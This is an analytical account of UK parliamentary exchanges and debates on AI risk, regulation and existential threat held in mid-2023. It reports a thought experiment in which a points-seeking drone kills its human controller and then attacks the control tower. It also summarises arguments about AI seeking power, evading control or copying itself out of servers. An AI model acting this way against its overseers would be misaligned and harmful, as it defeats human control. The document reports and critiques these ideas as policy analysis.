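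Jones's remarks came closer to what the government then did than anything else members said in these exchanges before 24 May. Sixteen days later Sunak announced a summit on evaluating the most significant risks. Others were also calling for tests, so Jones may not have influenced the decision, but he spoke first on testing and on Britain's role as a convenor, without mentioning extinction.

In reply, Scully mostly listed what the government was already doing. It had put more than £2.5 billion into AI since 2014 and promised £900 million for computing. Jones had asked for details of the Hiroshima AI process, which the G7 countries had just requested, but Scully told him about the Hiroshima accord, a separate agreement between Britain and Japan. He did not mention deepfakes or international facilities for testing advanced AI.

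He conceded a little on new laws, urging Jones "to exercise caution" before concluding that the government saw no need for them. He agreed that Jones was right to "talk about the dangers", but the only forecasts in his speech were about benefits, including a British economy 10.3% larger in 2030. Nobody asked him for a source, although Aaron Bell had asked an industry witness for one in January.

### 24 May: two messages on one day

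Sunak answered Prime Minister's Questions on the day he met the AI companies. Matt Warman, a Conservative who had raised AI with him two weeks earlier, asked him to map the jobs and regions that AI would affect most. Sunak replied that AI "has to be introduced safely and securely" and talked about investment in skills, according to *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023), Parallel Parliament's copy of the Hansard text. His answer did not cover the existential threats that Downing Street said he discussed that day.

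### After the readout

After the extinction statement of 30 May, Sunak said he was "looking very carefully" at the risk (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). His science ministers were slower to change their answers to Parliament. On 2 June, an MP asked what the "potential risks of emerging AI technologies" meant for the department's policies. Scully's answer on 14 June repeated several of Camrose's sentences from 22 May almost word for word, including a promise to hear "the full spectrum of viewpoints". Scully did not mention existential risk, the statement or the summit.

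Some MPs still found the subject funny. On 13 June the House laughed when the Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, introduced a Democratic Unionist MP with the words "Talking of AI, I call Jim Shannon", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023). Shannon then asked a serious question about scrutinising AI advances for the safety of people in the United Kingdom.

At science questions the next day, Alan Brown of the Scottish National Party asked whether Smith planned to legislate on AI. He had tabled the question on 8 June, the day after the summit announcement, according to UK Parliament's *Oral questions* (2023). His follow-up was about a present harm. Snapchat's chatbot had encouraged a journalist posing as a 13-year-old girl to meet a 35-year-old man, and given tips on hiding bruises from social workers. Smith said that the Online Safety Bill, then going through Parliament,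 covered AI.

Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative, drew a different lesson from that bill. He argued for regulating quickly instead of waiting for the technology to develop. In reply, Smith distinguished regulation from legislation, saying the government would regulate AI through existing regulators and might later place a legal duty on them.

Labour's front bench criticised the White Paper. Alex Davies-Jones called it "already out of date" and asked about training for workers. Lucy Powell, the shadow secretary of state, asked whether Smith agreed with the prime minister that it was "now defunct" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2023). Smith replied that the government's approach was "pro-innovation" and that Labour had nothing better to offer.

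Labour's policy was much stricter than the White Paper. Earlier in June, Powell had told *The Guardian* that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI, and compared this with the rules for medicines and nuclear power. Neither she nor Davies-Jones mentioned the policy on 14 June. They used Sunak's change of language to make the government look muddled, but didn't say whether they shared his concern about existential risk.

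### 26 June: the Lords ask about an "existential threat"

On 26 June, Lord Harries of Pentregarth, a crossbencher, asked in the Lords about progress towards a global agreement on advanced AI. He suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, as a possible model. Lord Clement-Jones then asked how Camrose would reconcile the White Paper's "tentative and voluntary" approach with "the Prime Minister saying that unregulated AI poses an existential threat to humanity", and whether a "screeching U-turn" was coming.

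This is the only question described here in which a member used the word "existential", and Clement-Jones attributed it to Sunak. He also made Sunak sound surer than he had been in public, since "discussing" a threat and "looking very carefully" at it don't amount to saying that it exists. Clement-Jones had chaired the committee that set superintelligence aside in 2018. His question showed that he had found an inconsistency and meant to use it to get stronger regulation, but not that he had changed his mind. Camrose rejected the word "tentative", praised the White Paper for being "agile", and didn't address the existential threat.

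Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate, a Conservative, said there was "nothing to fear but fear itself" and worried that overregulation would deprive Britain of the benefits of AI. Lord Reid of Cardowan, a former Labour home secretary, disagreed. He expected AI to be more intelligent than people "within a very short period" but to lack empathy. He said that anything without empathy was by definition psychopathic and would "achieve its ends by any means". He wanted rules in place before the technology became impossible to control (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

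Reid gave no source for his timing. His argument also has a gap, because a lack of empathy does not by itself make a machine dangerous. A pocket calculator has no empathy, but it is harmless because it has neither goals nor the power to pursue them. His point about "any means" is stronger and is close to Cohen's argument.

Camrose replied that opinions varied about whether and when AI would become more intelligent than people, "but the risk is there". He was afraid that Reid's scenario "will become reality" if the world did not take due account of the risk. Taken literally, this went well beyond the White Paper's "high impact but low probability". The answer was unscripted, and he may not have meant it so strongly. Still, he had accepted in Parliament that people might lose control of AI, and he did so because a member pressed him. Reid got a minister to defend the change of language, but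 he cannot have prompted it, because the exchange came a month after the readout.

The Archbishop of York then asked whether the summit would include anyone besides business leaders. Camrose promised him "a broad church".

### 4 July: Sunak before the Liaison Committee

The Liaison Committee, made up of the select committee chairs, questions the prime minister a few times a year. It met Sunak on 4 July, five days after the Commons held a general debate on AI. The House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2023) shows that Clark asked the questions on AI and had time for only five.

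Asked for the biggest benefit of AI and then the biggest danger, Sunak put the risks in four categories. The first was social and economic upheaval. The second was misuse, such as misinformation, cyber-attacks and child abuse images. The third was "tool use", in which AI models can act in the real world. The fourth was "capability overhangs", meaning abilities that a model may already have but that nobody has yet discovered. He said that this "kind of trends into the area of more existential risk" because of a "lack of understanding" of what the models might be able to do. He said national security risks were separate and that he could say little about them.

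Sunak used the word himself in front of MPs, but briefly and rather vaguely, without mentioning extinction or saying how likely it was. The Jersey Evening Post's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* reported a firmer remark, that the existential risk "must be taken seriously", but he said nothing like that in his answers to Clark.

Clark did not ask about extinction or follow up the reference to existential risk. He next asked which countries would attend the summit. Sunak spoke of "like-minded countries", although Camrose had told the Lords eight days earlier that he did not envisage excluding China. Sunak also said that an IAEA for AI was "long into the distance". Freddie Hayward, who sat through the session, thought this exchange was its only consequential part. In *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation*, Hayward (2023) complained that the chairs had no time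 to develop a line of questioning. He described exchanges about inflation, Ukraine and honours, but no question about extinction from any other chair.

Clark also asked whether there would be an AI bill in the autumn. Sunak refused to say, but he thought the government could probably do "lots of this without legislation" once it had worked out which safeguards it wanted. The possibilities he listed included "the reporting and licensing of large training runs", the long and costly computing jobs in which companies build their biggest models. Labour wanted licensing too.

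When Clark objected that the companies themselves were calling for legislation, Sunak replied that they wanted "guard rails". He said the first step was to "do safety evaluation on the models and have access to them", and some companies had already promised the government access.

Such a promise is useful, but a company can withdraw it, and a government with no legal power to inspect models could then do little. Clark might also have asked what the tests could prove, since he had heard Cohen's doubts about them in January. But the session was running late, and the committee moved on to small boats.

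Another MP followed up on the licences in a written question on 12 July, asking what the department was doing to bring in the measures Sunak had mentioned. Scully confirmed on 20 July that new safeguards "could include" the reporting and licensing of large training runs. He wrote that the government would first have to evaluate any proposal rigorously, and promised an update later in the year.

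## 29 June 2023: the Commons holds a general debate on AI

MPs debated AI at length in the Commons a month after the extinction statement was published and five days before Sunak met the Liaison Committee. Matt Warman, a Conservative backbencher who had been partly responsible for AI as a minister, opened by asking whether it was not extraordinary that the House had never held a general debate on "the issue of our age".

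Warman was right about the main chamber, but MPs had already debated AI in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room. Street Guide records a debate there in October 2021 on AI's effect on the economy and society, and the House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (2023) records another in April 2023 on its effect on jobs. The House of Commons Library's *Debate Pack* (2023) also lists a main-chamber debate on the technology industry for 19 June.

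Warman had applied for the debate on 5 June, six days after the extinction statement. He applied to the Backbench Business Committee, which allots time for debates proposed by backbenchers. According to the committee's *Representations* (2023), he said there was a real debate to be had about "how optimistic people are, or how scared they are of AI". He had listed sixteen supporters on his application form and said that plenty of other members were keen to take part.

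Nine members made speeches in a debate that lasted a little over two hours. The motion was in the usual neutral form, so they could raise whatever they liked. The official text is in Hansard (2023), and Street Guide has a copy with the speakers' names and times. The word "existential" appears once in the debate and "extinction" not at all, and nobody mentioned the extinction statement.

| Member | Main subjects | On catastrophe |
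|---|---|---|
| Matt Warman (Conservative) | Public services, gaps in the law, jobs | Told a story about a killer drone, then said it was untrue |
| Darren Jones (Labour) | Work and inequality | Warned against a "debate of doom and despair" |
| Greg Clark (Conservative) | Regulation and his committee's evidence | Called much of the talk "speculative" |
| Dawn Butler (Labour) | Discrimination and facial recognition | Nothing |
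| Jo Gideon (Conservative) | Transparency and skills | Said safeguards would come too late once AI was "beyond our control" |
| Robin Millar (Conservative) | How AI works, and the case against broad bans | Argued that a sudden takeover could not happen |
| John Nicolson (Scottish National Party) | Music and copyright | Nothing |
| Alex Davies-Jones (Labour front bench) | Jobs, skills and broadband | Mentioned risks "from the immediate to the existential" |
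| Paul Scully (minister) | The White Paper and the summit | Mentioned "unique risks" without naming any |

### Warman and the drone

Warman told the House about a drone experiment that an American colonel had described but that had never taken place. In the colonel's account, the drone earned points for destroying targets. When its human controller told it to spare some of them, it killed the controller for keeping it from earning points. When it was no longer allowed to do that, it attacked the control tower that relayed the controller's orders. Warman called this "the stuff of nightmares", then told the House that the colonel had misspoken.

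He pointed out that some members might have believed the story a few seconds earlier, and concluded that AI was already damaging public trust in technology, leadership and democracy. This is an odd conclusion to draw from the story, because AI was not to blame for it. Someone had misspoken at a conference and others had repeated the story.

Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) traced the story to Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who had told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society meeting in Britain. Hamilton later said it was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added, in a remark Warman left out, that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise "that this is a plausible outcome".

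The drone story matters because the imaginary drone protects its reward from the people who control it, as Michael Cohen had told the science committee a very capable system might do. The story is not evidence that any machine has behaved this way, but because it was a thought experiment, the Air Force's denial that it happened does not refute the reasoning either. Nobody in the debate asked the useful question of whether a real weapon trained on points could arrive at such a plan.

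Warman ended by arguing that the greatest risk "to progress in our public services" came from not using AI. This is plausible, since a health service that refuses a good scanner will miss some cancers. He also made the broader claim that "the real risk" was failing to seize every opportunity, because seizing them would let people "fend off the worst of AI".

Warman illustrated the broader claim with schools, saying pupils will hand in more fake essays if they know their teachers don't use ChatGPT. The argument works for cheating, and probably for fraud, because people who know a tool well are better at spotting its misuse, but it doesn't work for a danger that grows as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. Warman compared the risk of using too little AI only with the risk of people misusing it. He said the "most hyperbolic headlines" were mainly about old crimes done better, although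 many of that month's headlines had been about the end of humanity. He briefly mentioned, alongside antibiotics, that people might use AI to make bioweapons.

### Clark asks for cool heads

Clark's opinion on extinction carried more weight than any other backbencher's because he chaired the committee that had heard Cohen. He devoted about half a dozen sentences of his nearly half-hour speech to extinction. He said that some people had talked about AI's "catastrophic potential", but that much of what they suggested was "speculative, the work of fiction, and certainly in advance of any known pathway", and gave Warman's drone as his example. He accepted that there were "important threats", but wanted "cool, analytical heads, and concrete proposals for steps to take".

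He also complained of recent talk about AI "killing many humans in the next couple of years". He named nobody, but the phrase matches remarks by Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser on the new taskforce. Clifford had told TalkTV that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). Clifford was talking about cyber and biological weapons. He later said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*.

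Clark was therefore right to be wary of that forecast. But it concerned the catastrophic risk of people using AI to make weapons, and rejecting it does not address the risk of a machine escaping human control.

His phrase "any known pathway" is ambiguous. If he meant that nobody knew how to get from the AI of 2023 to a machine able to overpower humanity, he was right, and Cohen's fellow witness Michael Osborne had told him much the same. If he meant that nobody had explained how such a machine might come to harm people, he was wrong, because his own committee had heard an explanation, along with a proposal to ban one class of algorithm. Clark told the House that he would draw on the committee's evidence. He cited a firm that detects prostate cancer, a company that designs drugs, a professor of education and the police's use of facial recognition, but not Cohen or Osborne.

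He then listed the challenges that ministers should address, including bias, unexplained decisions, privacy, copyright, liability and international coordination. He did not list catastrophe, but the science committee included extinction in its own list of twelve challenges two months later.

David Davis, a Conservative, interrupted to say that international rules would be futile without China. Clark replied that countries can agree to stop a technology, and said that as far as he knew every country had acted against human cloning. This exchange might have helped Cohen's case, because Cohen's proposal needed a similar agreement, but Clark did not connect the two.

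### Millar's argument against a sudden takeover

Robin Millar was the only member who gave reasons for thinking that AI would not take over. He made "no pretence of expertise" and did not name his sources. He spoke for about twenty minutes, and his argument had three main steps.

Millar began by saying that AI is good at finding patterns. His example was a farm robot that identifies each plant it passes as a crop or a weed and sprays it accordingly. Such a system must have learned about a situation before it can deal with it. A driverless car that has encountered only swerving cars will not be able to handle a falling tree, whereas a teenager will after a few hours of lessons. He concluded that machines lacked "generalised intelligence".

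He said that AI therefore has no mind of its own and that "there is no ghost in the machine". He argued that AI could not have "motivation of its own origin" or go beyond the limits set by its programs and hardware.

Millar's last step was about hardware. AI is fast because it runs many calculations at once on many processors. According to Millar, the gains from making each processor more efficient had shrunk sharply by the later 2010s, so a tenfold increase in computing now needed roughly ten times as much hardware, or a great deal of money. Millar concluded that "basic engineering parameters" would prevent a "malevolent global intelligence" from catching people unawares.

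The first step described many systems in use in 2023 fairly well, but large language models less well. Millar and the Deputy Speaker had just watched ChatGPT write a speech about road pricing in the style of Winston Churchill, though no one had specially prepared it for that task. Even where the description was accurate, it did not address the future systems that the warnings were about.

The second step is true in a sense, but it doesn't answer Cohen's argument, which never required a machine with motives of its own. The imaginary drone acted without malice to score points, and it stayed within its program throughout. Millar himself supported Cohen's point a few minutes later, when he attacked the European Union's planned AI law and said that AI is "exceptionally good at finding loopholes in rules-based systems". Anyone who believes this has good reason to worry about a powerful system that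 follows its instructions in ways the people who wrote them never imagined.

He had already returned to Warman's drone and drawn from it the principle that a human must stay "in the loop" whenever a decision has serious consequences. That is good advice for most weapons, but the story is a poor argument for it, since in it the drone kills the human because he is in the loop.

Millar was right that the need for hardware makes an overnight leap less likely. He named central processing units, while developers were training the largest models mainly on graphics processors, but this hardly affects his argument because both cost money and companies need a lot of them. The need for hardware also gives governments something to monitor, because a company can't easily hide a huge computing centre. Sunak's suggestion five days later that companies might have to report large training runs depends on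 this.

Millar first said that the probability of a sudden take-off was "very small", then said a few sentences later that it could not happen. An "exceedingly expensive" project is still possible, and large companies were already paying for such projects. Warman had told the House that seven companies held 95% of the computing power for AI. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same machines. A model may also have abilities that nobody has found yet, which was one of the risks Sunak described to the Liaison Committee, so people could be surprised even if nobody bought more chips.

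Millar's argument is also only about speed, so at best he gave a reason to expect some warning. Cohen had allowed that superhuman AI might take another sixty years, and everything Millar said is compatible with sixty years of steady spending on hardware.

Millar used apocalyptic language about the economy. He quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb: "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds." He was referring to the destruction of jobs and whole sectors, which he thought Britain should accept and adapt to. He feared a future in which "reactionary hysteria" left Britain irrelevant.

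### Work, discrimination and one phrase from Labour

Darren Jones, who in May had warned of terrorists and cyber-attacks, spoke almost entirely about work. He feared that large American companies would take over tasks done by British workers and keep the profits, while the state paid for the unemployed with less tax revenue. He asked whether big tech would "pick up the tab" for their benefits and answered, "Of course not." He wanted workers to share the gains through better pay and shorter weeks.

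Someone had recently asked him whether AI would create "a world of despair" for his children. He said he was more worried about climate change, because people had known its causes and consequences in the 1970s and had done nothing. He meant the comparison to be hopeful, since there was still time to shape AI. But it is also a good argument for taking early warnings seriously, about extinction at least as much as about jobs.

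Dawn Butler, a former computer programmer, compared the House to three friends at a party. One gets drunk, one sits in the corner, and the third stays sober and drives everyone home. Butler was the sober friend in this comparison, and she warned against "automating discrimination". Her example was body mass index, which an astronomer and mathematician devised in the 1800s to describe the average man. Doctors now use it to decide who may have certain operations, although she said it discriminated against women, Asian men and black people. An AI system that learns from their records will repeat the error, and patients will find it harder to see and challenge.

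Butler also disagreed with Clark about evidence their committee had heard. Clark cited a National Physical Laboratory study that found no racial bias in the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition. Butler said the police's own report did show bias, particularly against black and Asian women. Members argued about this evidence in some detail, but did not do so for any claim about catastrophe. Butler asked for a digital bill of rights and binding rules, saying that Britain should "always err on the side of safety and ethics". This principle would also cover extinction, but she applied it to harms that were already happening. LBC, at least, found her the most newsworthy speaker. *Dawn Butler* (2023), its report, led with automated discrimination.

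When Jo Gideon warned about AI "beyond our control", she was worried about officials who rely on systems they cannot explain, which was a different concern from Cohen's. She had just described how the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud and ruined innocent families, who could not find out how it had reached its decisions. She also said that AI was thankfully not given to making things up, although Warman had already told the House about lawyers whose AI-written cases cited fictional references.

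John Nicolson, his party's culture spokesman, talked about ABBA's digital concert and young singers who might sign away the rights to their own voices.

Alex Davies-Jones, closing for Labour, said the party understood why people worried about AI's risks, "from the immediate to the existential", and wanted them treated carefully. This was the only use of the word "existential" in the debate, and it did not commit Labour to anything. In her next sentence she accused the government of failing to cover even the basics. The rest of her speech was mostly about jobs, skills and slow broadband.

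The White Paper proposed to test its approach and learn from the results, and Davies-Jones said this amounted to "hurt first, fix later". That is a serious complaint about a biased recruitment program, though an employer can at least correct the program and compensate the applicants. The complaint is stronger for extinction, which nobody could fix afterwards, but she did not make this point. She did ask Scully whether he had considered regulating foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built. He did not answer.

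### The minister's reply

Scully spoke for about ten minutes and praised the White Paper's flexibility. He said the summit would "consider the risks of AI, including frontier systems", and discuss how countries could reduce them together. Parallel Parliament's text of his full speech contains neither "existential" nor "extinction".

This was probably deliberate, or at least in character. Early in June Scully had warned against stressing "Terminator-style" risks over the good AI could do, according to the BBC's *Technology minister urges caution on AI 'Terminator' warnings*. In the debate he singled out Clark's advice to choose words carefully and keep cool heads, which he said went "to the heart of what we are talking about today". Yet three days earlier Viscount Camrose, from the same department, had told the Lords that "the risk is there" when a peer asked about AI that outgrows human control.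 No member asked Scully directly about that risk or about what "frontier systems" might do, so he could mention the summit without explaining what it was for.

### Did MPs resist the idea, or were they not interested?

Four of the nine speakers, Warman, Jones, Clark and Millar, pushed back against alarming talk about AI. They came from both main parties, and two of them chaired select committees. But Warman and Jones dismissed the alarmed mood rather than the argument behind it, and Clark relied on a story that nobody still believed. Only Millar tried to show that the danger was unlikely.

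Low interest is a bigger reason why few MPs made speeches. Attendance is unknown because Hansard does not record who sits in the chamber without speaking, but at least half of the sixteen MPs named on Warman's form did not make a speech. Thursday afternoon debates tend to draw fewer MPs because many are travelling to their constituencies. Alistair Carmichael, who applied for that day's fishing debate at the same meeting as Warman, had told the committee that the number of names on an application does not always match the number who turn up.

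The members who spoke mostly kept to subjects they already worked on. The chair of the business committee talked about workers, the culture spokesman about music, and Butler about the discrimination she had raised in January. They had time to cover other subjects, since Clark and Millar together spoke for about 45 minutes.

No MP argued in the debate that the scientists who signed the extinction statement might be right. Stephen Metcalfe, Aaron Bell, Tracey Crouch and Katherine Fletcher had all questioned Cohen about extinction, and Fletcher had pressed the technology companies on it in February, but none of them spoke on 29 June. If most of the House had been resisting the idea, one would expect somebody to have defended it. Clark and Millar did resist it, and Clark's scepticism mattered because his committee was about to report, but both were responding to newspaper headlines and an American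 colonel rather than to other MPs.

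## 24 July 2023: the Lords debate advanced AI and divide over extinction

Peers debated advanced AI for nearly three hours on 24 July. Ten of the 28 speakers used the word "existential", which only one MP had used in the Commons debate on 29 June. The official record is Hansard's *Lords Chamber* (2023), in volume 832, and Parallel Parliament (2023) also has the full text.

Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher and engineer, moved the motion. Several other crossbenchers had also asked for a debate on AI. He told the House that large language models had revived questions about existential risk. He also thought that events had made parts of the White Paper out of date and that ministers seemed to be rethinking it, so peers had a chance to influence what came next.

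### How the speakers divided

The table sorts the speakers by what they said about existential risk. Members argued for the risk if they told the House to take it seriously and gave a reason or cited an expert. They acknowledged it if they mentioned it, in their own words or somebody else's, and said no more about it. They doubted it if they disagreed with the warnings or distrusted the people giving them. The other speakers did not raise it, including those who spoke only of disasters humanity would survive. An asterisk marks a borderline case.

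| Position | Crossbench (15) | Labour (6) | Conservative (5) | Others (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the risk | Ravensdale | Chandos*, Watson | Fairfax | None | 4 |
| Acknowledged it | Bilimoria | Browne | Camrose (minister) | Clement-Jones* (Liberal Democrat), Bishop of Oxford* | 5 |
| Doubted it | Rees*, St John, Skidelsky* | Giddens | Stowell | None | 5 |
| Did not raise it | Anderson, Chartres*, Colville, Devon*, Freyberg, Harries, Houghton, Kakkar, Londesborough, Waverley | Bassam*, Primarolo | Holmes*, Udny-Lister | None | 14 |

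Half of the speakers raised the risk, and those who took a side split almost evenly. Every row of the table includes at least one crossbencher, one Labour peer and one Conservative, so the split did not follow party lines. Crossbenchers had asked for the debate and made up more than half of its speakers, but only Ravensdale among them argued that the risk was real. Lord Bassam of Brighton, closing for Labour, praised the crossbenchers' expertise, and most of them spoke about their own fields. Lord Kakkar and Lord Freyberg spoke about health care, Viscount Colville of Culross about journalism, the Earl of Devon about copyright and Lord Houghton of Richmond about weapons.

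Three of the borderline cases affect the balance. Viscount Chandos cited an expert but spent only a couple of sentences on the risk. Lord Rees of Ludlow and Lord Skidelsky were sceptical of the warnings but did not rule out the danger. If all three are counted as merely acknowledging the risk, three members remain on each side.

In the other borderline cases, the speakers' wording was vague. Lord Clement-Jones mentioned existential risk only as something Sunak talked about. The Bishop of Oxford, following Pope John Paul II, said that people were right to fear technology as a means of "self-destruction", but he meant technology in general. Four others may have had extinction in mind but did not mention it. Bassam cited warnings that AI's downsides "may become unmanageable", and Lord Chartres said that AI was advancing well ahead of people's capacity to control it. Lord Holmes of Richmond called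 AI an "existential issue" without saying that it threatened anyone's survival. Devon called much of the public debate "sensationalist".

Two peers acknowledged existential risk only very briefly. Lord Bilimoria listed many risks in the same order as the House of Lords Library briefing, which puts existential risk last. He called it "frightening, to say the least", then moved on to jobs. Lord Browne of Ladyton, who had brought up AGI in the May 2022 debate, now called AI "a potentially existential risk", like climate change. He spent the rest of his speech on how Whitehall coordinated its work on AI and on public trust in military AI.

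### Ravensdale and the arithmetic of unlikely disasters

Ravensdale accepted that there had been "much hyperbole" about AI risk but wanted the House to take it seriously. He cited the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, who had argued that unlikely climate disasters could justify heavy spending now. Ravensdale proposed treating the possible emergence of a superintelligence the same way but did not explain the reasoning.

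Weitzman starts from the idea that people can know a fair amount about the likely range of outcomes but very little about the extremes. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two probability curves for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both curves give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, but they differ at higher temperatures. The chance of at least 10°C is about 7 in 10 million on the curve with a "thin tail" and 1.4% on the one with a "fat tail".

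Suppose 10°C of warming would do £1,000 trillion of damage, a figure invented for this example. The expected loss is that damage multiplied by its probability.

- Thin tail: £1,000 trillion × 0.0000007 = £700 million
- Fat tail: £1,000 trillion × 0.014 = £14 trillion

A policy that removed the danger entirely would be worth 20,000 times as much on the second curve as on the first. But the two curves give the same chances of moderate warming, so those chances alone can't show which curve is right.

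The example leaves out that losses hurt more when people have less. Weitzman (2013) showed this in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* with a model that has only two futures, a normal one and a rare catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would leave people with a hundredth of their normal consumption. On one common assumption about how much people dislike risk, a policy that raises consumption by 1% is then worth 100 times as much in the catastrophe as in the normal future. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance, the policy's value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or 1.99, and slightly more than half of that comes from the catastrophe.

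If disasters become worse faster than they become rarer, this sum can grow without limit. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it implies that society should pay an infinite amount to prevent one unit of carbon emissions, which he called "an absurd result". He meant the theorem as a warning against ignoring the extremes. Another economist, William Nordhaus, pointed out that it holds only when the tail is fat and people strongly dislike risk.

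This reasoning is a good reply to the White Paper's phrase "high impact but low probability". Seven in 10 million and 1.4% are both low probabilities, but they justify very different amounts of effort. A government that has only classed the probability as "low" doesn't yet know whether it can leave the problem to a monitoring team.

The reasoning helps less in deciding how much to spend. Weitzman could at least compare his fat tail with 22 published estimates of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In 2023 nobody had comparable estimates for superhuman AI, only forecasts and surveys of opinion. Without some evidence about the odds, this reasoning would support spending heavily against any imaginable disaster.

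The money also has to reduce the risk. Ravensdale wanted a new state research body modelled on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science. It would research AI, help to develop regulation, begin to solve safety problems and give Britain a "unique competitive advantage". The safety work fits Weitzman's argument well, but the competitive advantage does not, because a body that helped Britain build more powerful AI could bring the danger closer. Michael Osborne had warned the science committee in January about a race to build such systems.

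Ravensdale also worried about speed, saying that climate change would take decades or centuries to have its full effect while AI was developing at "breakneck speed". He asked ministers to consider at least giving the White Paper's five principles legal force soon, so that regulators would have stronger powers.

### Cortés and the Aztecs

To show how suddenly the danger might arrive, Ravensdale described the morning in 1519 when the Aztecs saw the sails of Hernán Cortés's fleet. Within months, he said, Cortés and a few hundred men had conquered an empire of millions. He feared that people might one day see "a version of the white sails of Cortés on our own horizon".

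The comparison illustrates well that numbers are a poor defence against an opponent with unfamiliar abilities. But a few hundred Spaniards could not have conquered the Aztecs alone. The conquest took about two years, Cortés depended on tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed a great many of the defenders.

This weakens the idea of instant conquest, but the analogy still isn't reassuring. An AI seeking power might also look for human allies, and could probably find some by offering money or military advantage. The more hopeful difference is that people can decide what kind of AI to build, while the Aztecs had no say in whether Cortés sailed. Ravensdale wanted regulation because people have this choice.

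### Fairfax's five minutes on extinction

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative who later campaigned on the subject, was the only member to spend nearly all of a speech on existential risk. He mentioned the benefits of AI and some familiar harms, including the loss of jobs, which Goldman Sachs estimated might reach 300 million, before turning to extinction. He said that five minutes was "not long to discuss the possible extinction of humanity".

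He argued that machine learning had advanced enormously in ten years, and that AI systems might come to solve strategic problems better than human institutions do and could then "disempower humanity". He said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, thought this might become possible within five to twenty years. He added that researchers had made no significant progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, or on keeping control of it. Fairfax read out the extinction statement and said this was why senior scientists and the leaders of the main AI companies had signed it and were "shouting 'Fire!'"

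On 29 June, no MP had mentioned the statement. Fairfax took his reasons for alarm from scientists and company heads, not ministers. He presented the government mainly as a source of hope, because it had appointed Ian Hogarth to run its taskforce and was going to hold a summit.

Most of his case rested on authority. He did not explain why a very capable system would seek power or how it would kill people, which Michael Cohen had tried to do for the science committee. Five minutes may have been too short for that. His claim that two decades of "concentrated effort" had failed is also weaker than it sounds, since very few people worked on alignment for most of that time.

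Fairfax also left out part of a forecast by Richard Ngo of OpenAI. He cited Ngo as giving a 50:50 chance that by 2025 neural networks would understand that they were machines and would build all but the most complex apps unaided. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo put the chance at more than 50% and the deadline at the end of 2025, so Fairfax slightly understated his confidence. Fairfax did not mention that Ngo also expected the best humans to remain better at sticking to a plan over several days, and the systems to be unable to copy themselves out of secure servers. Those limits matter more to Cohen's scenario than apps do, because a machine trying to take over would have to keep to its plan and avoid capture. But they applied only to 2025, and Fairfax was asking peers to look further ahead.

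Near the end he asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. Most people would refuse, so the question is a good answer to anyone who thinks 5% is too small to worry about. But Britain, unlike the passenger, could not avoid the danger by refusing to take part, because a dangerous AI built abroad would still affect it. The comparison is therefore a better argument for an international agreement than for British rules, and Fairfax did say that AI, like a pandemic, "knows no boundaries".

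Although he feared the end of humanity, his proposals were fairly mild. He wanted regular risk assessments, outside audits, public consultation, incident reporting and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults. He did not ask for a pause or a ban. He mentioned the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that it was already too late and people could only "die with dignity", but he preferred Dylan Thomas's advice to "rage against the dying of the light".

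### Watson's race between nations

Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, thought the technological singularity was "no longer hypothetical but inevitable". He meant a point at which technical progress becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. His only support was the idea that technology advances exponentially, with each gain making the next one larger. Such trends can end when money or materials run short, and Robin Millar had argued in the Commons that this would happen to AI.

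Watson said that AI could prolong lives and eliminate famine, but that in the service of autocrats or nihilists "it could destroy us". He described the world as stuck in an international prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries must each choose whether to race ahead with AI or hold back. Each does best by racing alone and worst if only the other races. Both therefore race, although both would be safer if neither did.

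That describes the situation only if a country can win the race. Cohen had made this point in January with his example of a button on Mars that kills everyone. Watson seemed to recognise it, because he also said that the interests of Britain, China, Russia and Iran "align when faced with the consequences of uncontrolled AI".

Watson drew hope from sixty years without nuclear war. In the meantime he wanted Britain to keep investing in cyber-security and its own quantum computers, as a country would if it expected others to keep racing. He also wanted it to prepare for autonomous machines as urgently as for the next pandemic.

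Chandos, also from Labour, quoted Hinton's remark that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He said the existential risk was not "to be lightly dismissed as scaremongering", a word that Baroness Stowell of Beeston had used earlier in the debate. He then compared the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, in successive OpenAI systems. GPT-2 had 1.3 billion more than the first GPT, and GPT-3 had 173 billion more than GPT-2. He used these figures only to show how fast AI was changing and why regulators would struggle to keep up; a model's capability doesn't rise in proportion to its parameters. He spent most of his remaining time on regulation and fake news.

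### The doubters

Stowell, a Conservative, chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, which had just opened an inquiry into large language models. She spoke second and told peers not to let "scaremongering about the future" distract them from present opportunities and risks. She wanted her committee to separate hype from reality and distrusted both technology companies' "rosy outlook" and "doom-saying about the imminent collapse of civilisation".

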